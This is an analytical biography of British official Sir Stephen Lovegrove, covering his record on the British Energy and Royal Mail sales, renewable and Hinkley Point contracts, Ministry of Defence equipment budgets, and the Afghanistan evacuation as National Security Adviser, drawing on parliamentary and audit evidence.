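# Sir Stephen Lovegrove: his career from banker to permanent secretary, UK National Security Adviser and AUKUS envoy

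## From investment banking to the energy department, 1990–2016

Sir Stephen Lovegrove (born November 1966) is a British official and former investment banker. In 2004 he joined the Shareholder Executive, the government body that managed the state's stakes in companies, and he led it from June 2007. As permanent secretary, he ran the Department of Energy and Climate Change from February 2013 and the Ministry of Defence from April 2016. From March 2021 to September 2022 he was National Security Adviser, the senior official who advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on security. He chairs Rolls-Royce SMR, a developer of small nuclear reactors, according to *Stephen Lovegrove*, a profile by Lazard, the bank he now advises. Since April 2025 he has been the Prime Minister's Special Representative for AUKUS, the submarine and technology pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

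A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a British government department. Ministers decide policy, and they change with elections and reshuffles. The permanent secretary serves ministers of any party and turns their decisions into budgets, staff and contracts. The permanent secretary is normally also the department's accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money, mostly before the Public Accounts Committee. This group of MPs questions officials about the findings of the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending watchdog.

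In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), the chair, Margaret Hodge, asked which of four officials was accountable for a scheme, and Lovegrove replied that he was the accounting officer. When Hodge asked who took the decisions, he pointed to the department's procedures and to the colleague who ran the scheme. An accounting officer may thus have to defend a choice that ministers or a predecessor made, and much of the argument about Lovegrove's record concerns which choices were his.

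### The banker in Whitehall

Lovegrove graduated with a first in English from Corpus Christi College, Oxford, in 1989 and worked at Hydra Associates, a strategy consultancy for media companies, from 1990 to 1994. In 1995 he moved to Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, an investment bank later renamed after its owner, Deutsche Bank. He rose to head its European media team.

By 2004 he "was no longer finding banking very stimulating", he told the trade magazine Civil Service World (Marrs, 2014). A chance meeting with the cabinet secretary, Britain's top civil servant, led to a one-year contract as deputy director of the Shareholder Executive, which the government had created the year before. Until then, departments had no consistent approach to managing their shareholdings, according to the National Audit Office's *The Shareholder Executive and Public Sector Business* (2007).

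When O'Toole (2010) interviewed Lovegrove six years later, the Executive had 58 officials and oversaw 27 businesses with a combined turnover of £20 billion, among them the broadcaster Channel 4 and the Tote, a chain of bookmakers. Ministers wanted a good return from these businesses but usually owned them for some other reason, and the two aims could conflict. Auditors and MPs found that CDC, the state's investor in developing countries, earned high returns while neglecting development policy. Lovegrove told O'Toole that officials had since clarified CDC's objectives.

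### British Energy

*Sir Stephen Lovegrove*, a biographical note from SIPA at Columbia, where he is a visiting fellow, credits him with leading the sale of British Energy and the flotation of Royal Mail while at the Executive. The note is broadly right about his role in the British Energy sale.

British Energy owned eight nuclear power stations and generated about 13 per cent of the UK's electricity. The government had privatised it in 1996 and later helped rescue it in return for a claim on its cash flow that stood at 36 per cent by 2008. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which pays for dismantling the stations, held that claim. On 5 January 2009 EDF, a utility controlled by the French state, bought the company for £12.5 billion, of which the Fund received £4.4 billion.

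The National Audit Office's *The sale of the Government's interest in British Energy* (2010) describes how the price was reached. EDF first offered 705 pence a share and raised this to 765 pence in July 2008. The Shareholder Executive expected that offer to succeed, but several large private shareholders refused it. EDF said it was prepared to walk away, then offered 774 pence. The Executive had valued the shares at 703 pence. It had also left the bargaining to British Energy's board, so the last increase owed more to stubborn private investors than to the government's team. Energy prices, which were near a peak, also helped.

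The auditors concluded that the government had so far received good value, but they were less satisfied with the handling of risk. Taxpayers must pay to dismantle the old stations if the Fund runs short, yet the Executive did not formally assess how a change of owner might affect that liability. It considered an assessment unnecessary because British Energy's legal undertaking to run the stations prudently would continue under EDF. Edward Leigh, then chair of the Public Accounts Committee, saw "a systemic weakness" in the approach to risk, according to UK Parliament's *Report published on sale of Government's interest in British Energy* (2010).

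MPs also objected to the £4 million fee for the investment bank UBS. Lovegrove told O'Toole that it was "very small" for the size of the deal. The fee was about 0.1 per cent of the £4.4 billion that the Fund received. O'Toole's article valued the deal at half a billion pounds, which is far too low.

Ministers' main aim in the sale was for companies to build new nuclear power stations as early as possible without public subsidy, and price was secondary. EDF gave no binding promise to build, but it acquired some of the best sites in the country, including Hinkley Point in Somerset, and hoped to have a first reactor running by 2017. The National Audit Office judged that the sale's long-term value depended on whether new stations were built without subsidy.

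### Royal Mail

The second credit is inconsistent with the dates. Lovegrove left the Shareholder Executive in February 2013, when Mark Russell replaced him, as Chambers reported in a profile of Russell. The Executive sold 60 per cent of Royal Mail that October, at 330 pence a share, for £1.98 billion.

Lovegrove oversaw substantial preparation for Royal Mail's flotation. A review by Richard Hooper had recommended private capital for the company, relief from its pension debts and looser regulation. In April 2012 the government took over the historic pension scheme, whose £8.6 billion deficit had made Royal Mail technically insolvent and impossible to float. The regulator lifted most price controls that spring, and the government separated the Post Office from Royal Mail and kept it. Banks began to sound out investors late in 2012. Stringer's *DECC appoints new permanent secretary* quotes Edward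 Davey, a former minister for postal affairs, recalling nearly two years of work with Lovegrove, "not least on the reform of Royal Mail".

The decisions that caused the row came later. According to the National Audit Office's *The Privatisation of Royal Mail* (2014), the department published its objectives for the sale in April 2013 and announced a price range of 260 to 330 pence that September. With a strike ballot under way, officials put certainty of a sale ahead of price. The shares closed at 455 pence on the first day, a gain of 38 per cent, worth about £750 million to the buyers. The auditors found that the department had achieved its main aim but "could have achieved better value for the taxpayer". In the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee's *Royal Mail Privatisation*, the chair put the cost of the low price at around a billion pounds.

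One part of the criticism does concern events from Lovegrove's time. Royal Mail's flotation included three surplus London sites worth about £200 million, or 20 pence a share, and the National Audit Office doubted that the sale recovered their full value. Officials felt unable to exclude the sites because the proceeds from selling them were part of a restructuring plan that the European Commission had relied on when it approved state aid in early 2012.

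The government's announcement of his next post, *New Permanent Secretary for Ministry of Defence*, is more precise than the Columbia note. It credits him with overseeing "the development of strategies for the Royal Mail" and lists British Energy separately, among the holdings he disposed of.

### Contracts for difference

Lovegrove was appointed to the energy department after the Prime Minister, David Cameron, vetoed the recruitment panel's choice, David Kennedy, an economist and climate specialist. Cameron wanted "commercial experience and the ability to do deals", according to Ross in *Going in with our eyes open*. Ministers had already settled the direction of energy policy. The remaining task was to get private companies to build the low-carbon power stations it required, mainly through contracts for difference.

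Such a contract guarantees a generator a fixed price, the strike price, for each unit of electricity. Suppose an offshore wind farm has a contract at £150 per megawatt-hour, one of the prices the department offered, and produces a million megawatt-hours in a year.

- If the market price is £50, the farm earns £50 million from sales. A public body, the counterparty, tops this up by £100 per megawatt-hour, or £100 million.
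- If the market price is £170, the farm earns £170 million and pays £20 million back.

Its income is £150 million either way, before adjustment for inflation. The counterparty collects the top-ups from electricity suppliers, who can pass them on to their customers. The older scheme, the Renewables Obligation, paid generators a premium on top of the market price, so their income moved with the market. A guaranteed price makes a project safer to lend to, which should make it cheaper to finance.

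The department did not expect to award the first contracts under the full scheme until December 2014, and it feared that developers would stop investing while they waited. In March 2013, a month after Lovegrove arrived, it invited applications for early contracts. It received 57 applications and signed eight contracts in May 2014, five for offshore wind farms and three for plants that burn biomass.

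The National Audit Office's *Early contracts for renewable electricity* (2014) found that these eight had committed up to £16.6 billion, or 58 per cent of the money available for renewable contracts up to 2020–21, without price competition. Officials had set one strike price for each technology, high enough to give the most expensive project they needed an acceptable return. Cheaper projects could therefore earn more than it took to get them built, and the contracts had no clause to recover the excess. The early contracts did give developers certainty at least five months sooner than the full scheme would have.

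Simon Virley, one of Lovegrove's directors general, told the Public Accounts Committee that consumers would pay about £2 billion, or 17 per cent, less for the eight projects than under the old scheme. Lovegrove defended linking the strike prices to inflation, saying that developers who had to carry that risk themselves would have asked for a higher price at the start. This seems fair, but the comparison with the old scheme did not answer the auditors, who were asking about an auction, and the department had acknowledged that competition might later show some of its prices to be too high. That October Hodge said the department had "failed to adequately secure best value for consumers", in a statement on the committee's *Early contracts for renewable electricity* (2014).

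Offshore wind contracts awarded in September 2017 were priced at £57.50, compared with £140 to £150 for the early ones. The mistake was smaller than this gap suggests, because the technology had become much cheaper in between. The idea of early contracts dates from 2011, before Lovegrove's time at the department, but he was its accounting officer when it fixed the budget in November 2013 and signed the contracts in May 2014.

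### Hinkley Point C

The government used the same type of contract for the first new British nuclear power station in over twenty years. EDF and CGN, a Chinese state company, agreed to build two reactors at Hinkley Point at their own expense, which was then about £18 billion. In return they get £92.50 per megawatt-hour, in 2012 prices and rising with inflation, for 35 years. The price falls to £89.50 if EDF builds a second station of the same design at Sizewell. The companies receive nothing until the plant generates power, and if the project runs far beyond 2029, they lose a year of the contract for each further year of delay.

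Lovegrove's department agreed the commercial terms in 2013. Over the rest of his tenure, the expected bill for consumers grew fivefold. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), MPs cited an October 2013 forecast of £6 billion in top-ups and a March 2016 forecast of £30 billion. The strike price had stayed the same, but forecasts of the market price had dropped, which widened the gap that consumers must fill.

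Lovegrove, whom the committee had called back from the Ministry of Defence, argued that a bigger top-up is good news for households because it means wholesale electricity has become cheaper. That is largely true of a household's whole bill, provided suppliers pass on the savings, since the plant would supply only about 7 per cent of the country's electricity. His argument does not show whether consumers could have had that 7 per cent for less.

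The National Audit Office judged in *Hinkley Point C* (June 2017) that the deal had "locked consumers into a risky and expensive project". The auditors thought the total cost might have been lower if the government had taken on some of the construction risk, as New Power reported in *Hinkley Point C deal locks consumers into risky and costly project*. The department had never worked out what this would mean for bill-payers. The disagreement is mostly about the cost of capital. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, pointed out that the government could borrow at 2 to 4 per cent, while the developers expected a return of more than 8 per cent, which consumers pay for through the strike price.

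Lovegrove replied to the Public Accounts Committee that officials had no discretion. The coalition government wanted private finance to keep the project off its balance sheet. It had promised not to subsidise new nuclear power and wanted to protect the public from cost overruns. Ministers had given an "explicit instruction" on the structure, he said, so detailed analysis of the options they had rejected "would not have been a fruitful use of time". John Kingman, formerly of the Treasury, backed him and added that construction risks remain when the state takes them on. Lovegrove could also cite a recent £1.5 billion rise in the cost estimate, all of which fell on the developers.

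That protection is real, but the missing analysis is the weak point in his defence. Ministers were entitled to refuse the construction risk, but without it nobody could tell them or Parliament how much their refusal added to the strike price. The £30 billion of top-ups also fitted the promise of no subsidy only on a generous reading. Chris Huhne, energy secretary in 2010, had defined the promise to allow any support that was open to low-carbon power in general.

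MPs also asked why nobody had reopened the price as wind power became cheaper. Lovegrove called it "fanciful" to think the deal would have survived this. EDF's finance director had resigned in protest, rating agencies had downgraded the company, and its main union was suing it. These events are good evidence that EDF would not have accepted a lower price, though they do not settle whether Britain should still have gone ahead. When Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, a committee member, asked about cancellation, Lovegrove said he did not think it was a bad deal for consumers and passed the question to Alex Chisholm, who had taken over as permanent secretary in July 2016.

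The dates support his account, and they also count against the Columbia note's claim that he oversaw "the signing of the deal". Theresa May's government reviewed the contract for six weeks and signed it off in September 2016, as Rutter (2017) reported in *Idea of better deal on Hinkley Point 'fanciful'*. Lovegrove had by then been at the Ministry of Defence for five months. He oversaw the agreement on price and about three years of negotiation, but others made the final decision.

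## Running the Ministry of Defence, 2016–2021

Lovegrove led the Ministry of Defence alongside the defence secretary, who decided policy and answered to Parliament for it, and the Chief of the Defence Staff, who headed the armed forces and was the government's main military adviser. As permanent secretary, Lovegrove was the government's main civilian adviser on defence, ran the ministry's civil service and, as accounting officer, answered for the ministry's spending. He and the Chief of the Defence Staff set the ministry's strategy together, within limits set by ministers.

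The pandemic illustrated the split. Lovegrove told the Public Accounts Committee in May 2020 that the ministry was letting suppliers claim payment before they delivered, and that he had written to the big defence companies to say their staff were critical workers. He and the Chief of the Defence Staff together held regular calls with health officials about where the forces could help.

Most of the equipment budget goes to the heads of the navy, army, air force and Strategic Command, which runs shared services such as intelligence and IT. These commands decide what they need and must stay within their budgets, while separate delivery organisations manage the projects. Lovegrove said he had cut the spending powers of commands that missed their targets or broke the rules, but would give an example only in private.

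He served four defence secretaries in five years: Michael Fallon, Gavin Williamson, Penny Mordaunt and Ben Wallace. Under all four, the equipment programme cost more than the ministry could afford.

### How the ministry costs its Equipment Plan

The Equipment Plan sets out what the ministry intends to spend on buying and maintaining equipment over the next ten years. It takes up more than 40 per cent of the defence budget. The ministry introduced it in 2012, after promising far more than it could pay for, and the National Audit Office reviews each edition.

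The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2018 to 2028* (2018) shows how officials reach a total from about 2,000 separate cost lines:

- Project teams in the delivery organisations forecast costs of £180.9 billion.
- The commands added £21.2 billion, mostly for newer projects that they still managed themselves.
- They took off £3.5 billion for planned savings that they had not yet assigned to any project, and £3 billion because they expected some projects to slip.
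- Head office took off £2.2 billion for efficiencies it had identified but was not yet confident of achieving.

After small corrections, this came to £193.3 billion. The budget was £186.4 billion, including £6.2 billion of contingency, so the plan was about £7 billion short.

The method leaves a lot of room for optimism. Teams have usually forecast at the 50 per cent level, at which a project is as likely to cost more than forecast as less. The planners of Hinkley Point C used 80 per cent. Teams also budget only for risks they think are likely, and leave out the rest. In 2018 the likely risks were worth £11.3 billion and the others £19.7 billion. The ministry hopes that the two roughly cancel out, since some of the likely risks will never happen. But if the likely risks had a three-in-four chance on average and the others one in four, the plan would hold £2.8 billion too much for the first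 group and £4.9 billion too little for the second.

The ministry's independent cost assessors thought the 2018 forecast was £3 billion too low, or £13.9 billion at worst. The savings were also doubtful. Charlie Pate, the ministry's finance director, admitted to the Public Accounts Committee in 2020 that the ministry had not delivered its efficiency savings in previous years.

### The funding gap

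In April 2017, a year after Lovegrove arrived, the Public Accounts Committee warned that the ministry's equipment plan was at risk of becoming unaffordable. The ministry had failed to protect £10 billion set aside for new needs, according to Shephard Media's *Challenges to UK equipment plan*. Auditors then found each of the next four plans unaffordable.

| Plan | Most likely shortfall | Shortfall if the identified risks materialise |
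|---|---|---|
| 2017–27 | at least £4.9 billion | £20.8 billion |
| 2018–28 | £7.0 billion | £14.8 billion |
| 2019–29 | £2.9 billion | £13 billion |
| 2020–30 | £7.3 billion | £17.4 billion |

The National Audit Office calculated the first pair of figures in *The Equipment Plan 2017 to 2027* (2018). The rest are the ministry's estimates, and the auditors thought those for 2018 and 2020 were probably too low.

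The table does not show a reliable trend because the ministry kept changing its method. The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2019 to 2029* gives a much smaller gap than the reports before and after it. In 2019 the ministry reduced the plan's budget to reflect limits on what the commands could sign. A year later it kept similar limits but did not reduce the budget, which made the new gap look smaller than it would have under the 2019 method. When the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the changes were meant to hide something, Lovegrove said they were not, though he conceded that the ministry sometimes made life difficult for itself.

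For 2020 he sent the committee a shorter update instead of the usual report, as Wallace (2021) told Parliament. The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2020 to 2030* (2021) found that the update's financial analysis was as deep as before, but that it gave less information about individual projects.

The timing of the shortfall mattered at least as much as its size, because savings that might arrive in 2028 could not pay bills due in 2021. In the 2018 plan, 84 per cent of the shortfall fell in the first four years. The 2020 plan was £8.3 billion short in its first five years and slightly in surplus after that.

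### What Lovegrove told Parliament

Lovegrove accepted that the plan was unaffordable, telling the Public Accounts Committee in May 2020 that this "has never been contested by the Department or by me". But he argued that an unaffordable plan did not have to lead to overspending. His first duty was to spend no more than Parliament had granted, and the ministry stayed within that limit by postponing projects or reducing their scope. In 2018–19, for example, it saved money by delaying work on a successor to the Astute-class attack submarines and the introduction of the Protector drone.

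Lovegrove acknowledged that each postponement pushed a "bow wave" of costs into later years and made it bigger. Peter Grant, a member of the committee, asked whether he would suffer more for overspending than for failing to deliver the plan. Lovegrove said he did not know, but that the consequences of overspending would be "extremely severe", and he later spoke of "a departmental and personal humiliation". (The ministry had needed extra money from Parliament the year before for armed forces pensions, which he described as largely outside its control.) He named no comparable penalty for late or missing equipment. Given these incentives, it is unsurprising that officials kept deferring projects, even though the auditors found that this raised the total cost.

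Geoffrey Clifton-Brown suggested cutting some projects outright. Lovegrove replied that the government had done this in 2010, when it cancelled whatever it had not yet signed for and ended up with an incoherent force. The 2015 defence review restored capabilities but ordered too much, relying on "over-aspirational and unsubstantiated efficiency targets". He wanted to keep the existing programme going so that ministers could choose properly in a full review, with several years of funding attached. When Grant complained that the committee had heard the same answers two years earlier, Lovegrove said it would keep hearing them until that review took place.

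This is a fair answer on the big choices, because an official cannot cancel a class of warship that ministers have promised. The Treasury had also eased the problem by providing an extra £1 billion to £1.5 billion in each of the previous three years.

Officials were themselves responsible for the quality of the ministry's numbers, but the National Audit Office found that head office lacked the data, staff and remit to check the commands' figures properly. The ministry had discovered errors in three successive plans after publishing them. Only 41 per cent of its finance staff were qualified or part-qualified, and Lovegrove admitted that progress was slower than he wanted.

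He could point to some improvement in delivery. The share of projects that were late fell from 80 per cent in 2009 to 46 per cent in 2019, and the average delay of 26 months was about the same as in Australia and the United States.

Lovegrove also gave evidence on the ministry's annual accounts to the Commons Defence Committee in November 2017 and October 2018. In February 2021 Tobias Ellwood, by then the committee's chair, joined a Public Accounts Committee hearing as a guest and questioned him. Ellwood listed delays to armoured vehicles, helicopter radar and support ships for the aircraft carriers, and argued that the armed forces needed still more money. Lovegrove agreed, and said that nobody at the ministry had been slack in putting its case to the Treasury.

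### The Modernising Defence Programme and the 2020 settlement

The first attempt at a reset was the Modernising Defence Programme, a review that Williamson launched in January 2018. It began halfway through the ministry's budget round, so officials gave up trying to balance the budget over ten years and concentrated on the first year. They had promised Parliament emerging findings by July, but produced only a short statement of broad themes.

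The final report came out on 18 December 2018. The programme had not closed the gap, though the government said in its 2019 response to the House of Commons Defence Committee that it had established "a set of policy approaches and capability investments". The Public Accounts Committee called the ministry's progress "woeful", according to PoliticsHome's *Defence chiefs slammed by MPs for ‘woeful’ progress*. The ministry replied that it had secured another £1.8 billion and cut forecast costs by £9.5 billion through efficiencies, Army Technology reported. The auditors later counted the review among the "missed opportunities" to set priorities.

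The November 2020 settlement was much larger. The government gave defence £16.5 billion more over four years than the ministry had been expecting. In February 2021, Lovegrove told the Public Accounts Committee that he now had "four years of solid, guaranteed money". Air Marshal Richard Knighton, who oversaw military capability, said he had not seen an increase on this scale in 30 years in the air force.

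Clifton-Brown asked several times how much of the new money would go towards closing the funding gap. Pate could not say, though he put the gap in those four years at £6.6 billion. Lovegrove said the ministry would first remove equipment it needed less, then use some of the new money to cover the remaining deficit and spend the rest on new capabilities. The details had to wait for ministers and the Integrated Review, the government's wider review of security and foreign policy.

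The National Audit Office had meanwhile identified several costs that the 2020 plan did not cover:

- The ministry faced at least £20 billion of likely spending on equipment outside the plan. It had not budgeted in full for replacing ageing equipment such as minehunters, or for completing new submarines and combat aircraft.
- It had already deducted £25.1 billion from its forecasts for savings and delays, including £3.7 billion of efficiencies that it had no plans in place to achieve.
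- It had no contingency for 2020–21, having spent the reserve at the start of the year to narrow the gap.
- Stopping the decline of its buildings and bases, which are outside the Equipment Plan, would take another £4.8 billion over four years.

Lovegrove said the Treasury had agreed to the missing contingency. After nearly five years in charge of the ministry's finances, he also conceded that its handling of contingency was "probably quite a long way away from best practice". The Public Accounts Committee's *New defence money potentially lost in “funding black hole”* (2021), published in March, the month he left, called the position "highly destabilising for defence".

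The new money balanced the plan on paper. The National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2021 to 2031* (2022) reported a surplus of £4.3 billion, which depended on £22 billion of assumed cost reductions. The next edition also showed a balanced plan, but the National Audit Office's *Equipment Plan 2023 to 2033* reported a deficit of £16.9 billion, the largest since the plan began. Lovegrove had told MPs that his successor would be "no doubt cursing me on occasion". Two years of decisions and price rises came between his departure and that deficit, but the ministry was already counting savings before securing them when he ran it.

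### Nuclear submarines

Nuclear projects made up about a quarter of the 2018 plan. The largest is Dreadnought, which will replace the four Vanguard submarines that carry Britain's nuclear weapons. According to the National Audit Office, officials rebuilt their nuclear cost forecasts from the bottom up in summer 2017. They then raised planned spending over the first four years by 26 per cent to keep Dreadnought on schedule and within its £31 billion lifetime forecast. In April 2018 the ministry set up the Defence Nuclear Organisation to oversee this work.

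Dreadnought also has its own £10 billion contingency at the Treasury, a protection other projects lacked. The ministry drew £705 million from this contingency over two years to keep the programme on time. Lovegrove was the accounting officer throughout, though the auditors attribute these changes to the ministry rather than to him personally.

His own evidence on the subject is mostly about neglected maintenance and infrastructure. In May 2020 Bernard Jenkin, another senior MP, asked the ministry's witnesses how far late decisions by ministers had caused overspends on nuclear infrastructure. Lovegrove told the Public Accounts Committee that officials sometimes misjudged the maintenance schedule, and that money sometimes went to "more eye-catching frontline capability" instead. The following February he said that the nuclear programme and the ministry's communications systems had both built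 up "very significant debts", meaning years of overdue renewal. He had discussed with the head of the nuclear organisation how to give it more financial margin, so that a cash shortage in one year would not force bad decisions.

### The Black Lives Matter dispute

On 5 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Lovegrove sent an email stating that systemic racial inequality "has deep roots within UK society, including Defence". He signed it off with the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter, according to *The BLM takeover of Whitehall*, a hostile opinion piece in The Critic. *Top MoD mandarin*, from the Spectator's Steerpike gossip column, quotes him telling staff on a call that month that supporting Black Lives Matter was "not a political position whatsoever". He argued that it endorsed no particular organisation, only the principle that society had a problem to fix. Jacob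 Rees-Mogg, then minister for government efficiency, objected in February 2022, when Lovegrove was already National Security Adviser. Rees-Mogg said permanent secretaries should be "completely apolitical", though they could mark state occasions such as Remembrance Sunday (The London Economic, *Fury as Rees-Mogg says senior civil servants should not show support*). A civil service representative defended staff who expressed support for anti-racism (Barnett, *Civil service rep defends support of BLM after Rees-Mogg blasts 'wokeness'*, 2022). Lovegrove's distinction between a principle and an organisation is reasonable, but he made it harder to maintain by using a slogan that campaigners also used. The press reports describe one email and one call, so they do not show that he routinely signed official correspondence this way.

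## National Security Adviser, 2021–2022: Afghanistan, Ukraine and arms control

As National Security Adviser, Lovegrove had wider influence than he'd had running a department, but less direct control. The adviser answers to the Prime Minister and has to get departments run by other people to work together. David Cameron created the post in 2010 along with the National Security Council, the cabinet committee where ministers decide security and foreign policy. Advisers have also managed the heads of the intelligence agencies and led the government's defence reviews, according to the Institute for Government's *National security adviser*.

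Lord Ricketts, the first adviser, described the work in *Speaking Truth to Power*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. The adviser sets the council's agenda, checks the papers and follows up on decisions. He or she also accompanies the Prime Minister to meetings, deals with foreign counterparts and leads the Cabinet Office's national security staff. Ricketts found this more than a full-time job.

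Boris Johnson first gave the post to David Frost, his chief Brexit negotiator, in June 2020. Frost, a former diplomat, was a political appointee, whereas previous advisers had been neutral civil servants. Ricketts objected that Frost had worked mainly on EU affairs and that nobody could be sure whether his advice reflected his own politics or the judgement of professionals. Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor, told the Commons that Frost had "no proven expertise in national security". Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that a prime minister could choose an adviser "appropriate to the needs of the hour".

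The Brexit talks delayed Frost's start until 1 February 2021. *No 10 replaces Frost as National Security Adviser days before he starts* (BBC News, 2021) reports that Johnson moved him to another Brexit role days before that date and appointed Lovegrove. Johnson gave no reason. Whitehall sources suggested that the move had more to do with Brexit, though the BBC noted that some might see it as part of a wider change of personnel at Downing Street. Lovegrove's appointment answered Ricketts's objection about neutrality and partly answered his objection about expertise. Lovegrove had spent five years at the Ministry of Defence but, unlike his four predecessors, had never been a diplomat.

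### The Integrated Review

The government published the Integrated Review on 16 March 2021. Lovegrove became National Security Adviser at about that time, so he inherited the review and had to carry it out. He summarised its aims in a July 2022 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *The Future of Arms Control, Strategic Stability, and the Global Order*. Britain would seek an advantage through science and technology, help reshape the international order, strengthen resilience and invest in security at home and abroad. He said these aims responded to renewed competition between powerful states and to technological change.

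In *Sir Stephen Lovegrove speech at the Council on Geostrategy*, given in September 2021, Lovegrove argued that the fall of Kabul the month before had not made the review out of date. He called the idea that the United States was in terminal decline "eyewash" and cited AUKUS, announced the previous night, as an example of the review's approach in action. He also drew lessons from Afghanistan, saying that the collapse of an Afghan army larger and better equipped than the Taliban showed how much morale counted, and that Britain should be frank about where it depended on others.

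He told the same audience that the defence equipment plan was "in balance", though that depended on savings the ministry had yet to make. He also called for "a generational refresh" in the security debate, with more specialists on Asia's rising powers and more technical experts. He said the civil service would need a "substantial cultural shift" to let such outsiders into policymaking, which might not be quick.

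### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan by May 2021. President Biden confirmed the withdrawal on 14 April 2021 but postponed the deadline, and the other NATO countries also withdrew. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August. Operation Pitting, the British airlift, evacuated about 15,000 people in two weeks.

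That October, Lovegrove told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers, that the National Security Council had met four times on Afghanistan that year. He had chaired 14 meetings of officials in COBR, the government's crisis committee, and his deputy, David Quarrey, had chaired 28. Quarrey's meetings, held between April and August, dealt with keeping the embassy open, speeding up resettlement and supporting the Afghan state.

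Officials expected the Taliban to dominate an eventual government, but they thought the existing Afghan government would survive until at least the end of 2021 and that British diplomats would be able to stay. Lovegrove said officials had considered a faster collapse but thought it unlikely, and that the Americans were still promising on 10 June to help keep diplomats in Kabul.

He insisted that plans had existed for a fast collapse too. A Ministry of Defence team had flown to Kabul on 21 April to review the airlift plan. But the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Missing in action* (2022) found "apparently no plan in place" for such a collapse. Both accounts are partly right, because the armed forces had a plan for flying people out, but the government had not decided which Afghans should get a seat, apart from those it had employed.

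Journalists, judges and activists who had supported British aims had to rely on a scheme called Special Cases, which the Foreign Office began to design only after Kabul fell. Officials sent the foreign secretary their proposals on 19 and 21 August, and civilian evacuation ended on the 26th. The scheme evacuated 483 people. A whistleblower told MPs that he believed nobody on the team choosing whom to evacuate had studied Afghanistan. Outside groups often offered their expertise without success, an example of the insularity Lovegrove complained of in his September speech.

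Lovegrove called the evacuation "a qualified success". Officials had expected to bring out about 3,000 people by the end of September under the scheme for Afghans who had worked for Britain, but the total was between 7,000 and 8,000. Beating a low forecast is weak evidence of success, and the Ministry of Defence had made an even lower one in February 2021, when it estimated that between 290 and 829 former staff and relatives might need to move. Lovegrove was still the ministry's permanent secretary then, though the committee did not link him personally to the estimate. A year later, 1,000 people whom the government had accepted as eligible were still in Afghanistan.

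The Foreign Affairs Committee blamed the Foreign Office most, and blamed ministers more than officials. It also found that the National Security Council had failed to coordinate planning across departments. UK Defence Journal's *Government slammed for handling of Afghanistan withdrawal* reported that MPs wanted the National Security Adviser to accept some responsibility. The criticism seems fair, because coordination was Lovegrove's job and 42 meetings of officials had not settled who should get a seat on the evacuation flights. But an adviser can only raise a subject with a prime minister, and HSToday reported that the joint committee told Johnson it was troubled by a significant fall in his engagement with the council.

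Tom Tugendhat, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Lovegrove why senior officials had stayed on holiday as Kabul fell, and said he believed Lovegrove had been away too. Lovegrove replied that Whitehall did not rely on "single points of failure" and that he had never felt a lack of senior engagement. Sir Philip Barton, the Foreign Office's permanent secretary, however, admitted that his own absence had affected officials working on the crisis.

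### The Nowzad decision

MPs traced one evacuation decision as far as Lovegrove. The decision concerned the Afghan staff of Nowzad, an animal charity in Kabul whose campaign to leave had attracted heavy press coverage. Foreign Office officials had not given them priority. At about 1.30 on the morning of 25 August, the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, tweeted that the staff had been cleared to come forward. The officials were puzzled and turned to Lovegrove. One of them, Nigel Casey, recorded in an email that Lovegrove had agreed to ask No 10 urgently what it wanted. Soon afterwards Lovegrove phoned to confirm that the Foreign Office should call the group forward.

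Lovegrove told the Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2022 that he did not recall speaking to No 10, and that his call logs and emails showed no record of it. He thought he had probably used a half-hour gap between meetings to check with his own staff that the charity's workers were eligible. He was certain he had not spoken to Johnson, but described his memory of the morning as "far from perfect". When Chris Bryant, a committee member, told him he was speculating, Lovegrove agreed. He also said that Nowzad was on the list of eligible organisations, then acknowledged that he had never seen the list.

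The committee did not accept this account, and thought it "clearly nonsensical" that the Foreign Office would ask him who was eligible under a scheme it ran itself. Tugendhat had seen the two submissions that set up the scheme, and they listed charities only as a category, without naming Nowzad.

Several senior officials believed Johnson had made the decision. Both he and Wallace denied it. The emails and testimony establish that Lovegrove passed on the go-ahead, but not who gave it to him, or whether anyone did. No one had taken notes. The charity's staff never got into the airport, and its British founder flew out with the animals on 28 August.

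The government first replied on 26 May 2022, when James Cleverly, a Foreign Office minister, stressed that the speed of the takeover had surprised even the Taliban (Cleverly, 2022, *James Cleverly responds to an Urgent Question on evacuations from Afghanistan*). The full response in July was largely about the Foreign Office. In it, the government accepted that there were "fundamental lessons to learn" (Dunton, 2022, *FCDO admits it has ‘fundamental lessons to learn’ from Afghan exit*) and acknowledged "many shortcomings" in the Special Cases scheme, but denied having deliberately misled the committee. One MP accused the government of "not listening" (Forces News, *Government 'not listening' after response to Afghanistan withdrawal report*).

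### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Much less is publicly known about Lovegrove's part in the response to Ukraine. Ministers decided on measures such as sending anti-tank missiles in January 2022, and his advice to them is confidential. He did tell CSIS that he and others had questioned the Russian build-up on the border before the invasion, were told it was an exercise, and did not believe it.

He said Britain's aims were largely those of the Ukrainian government. President Zelensky wanted Russian troops out, and it was up to him to decide which borders that meant and whether to proceed in phases. Lovegrove condemned Russia's nuclear threats as reckless but noted that Russia had not backed them up with activity on the ground. He said the West should keep its own messages "measured, predictable, and sensible" so that nobody miscalculated.

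His office had also checked the Integrated Review against the war, and he thought its basic analysis held. He conceded that the government had not expected war on this scale so soon and would need to pay more attention to non-aligned countries, many of which did not share the Western view of the conflict. He visited Delhi the same month. The government revised the review in March 2023, after he had left, and added £5 billion for munitions and the nuclear programme. That suggests the strategy needed more adjustment than he had allowed.

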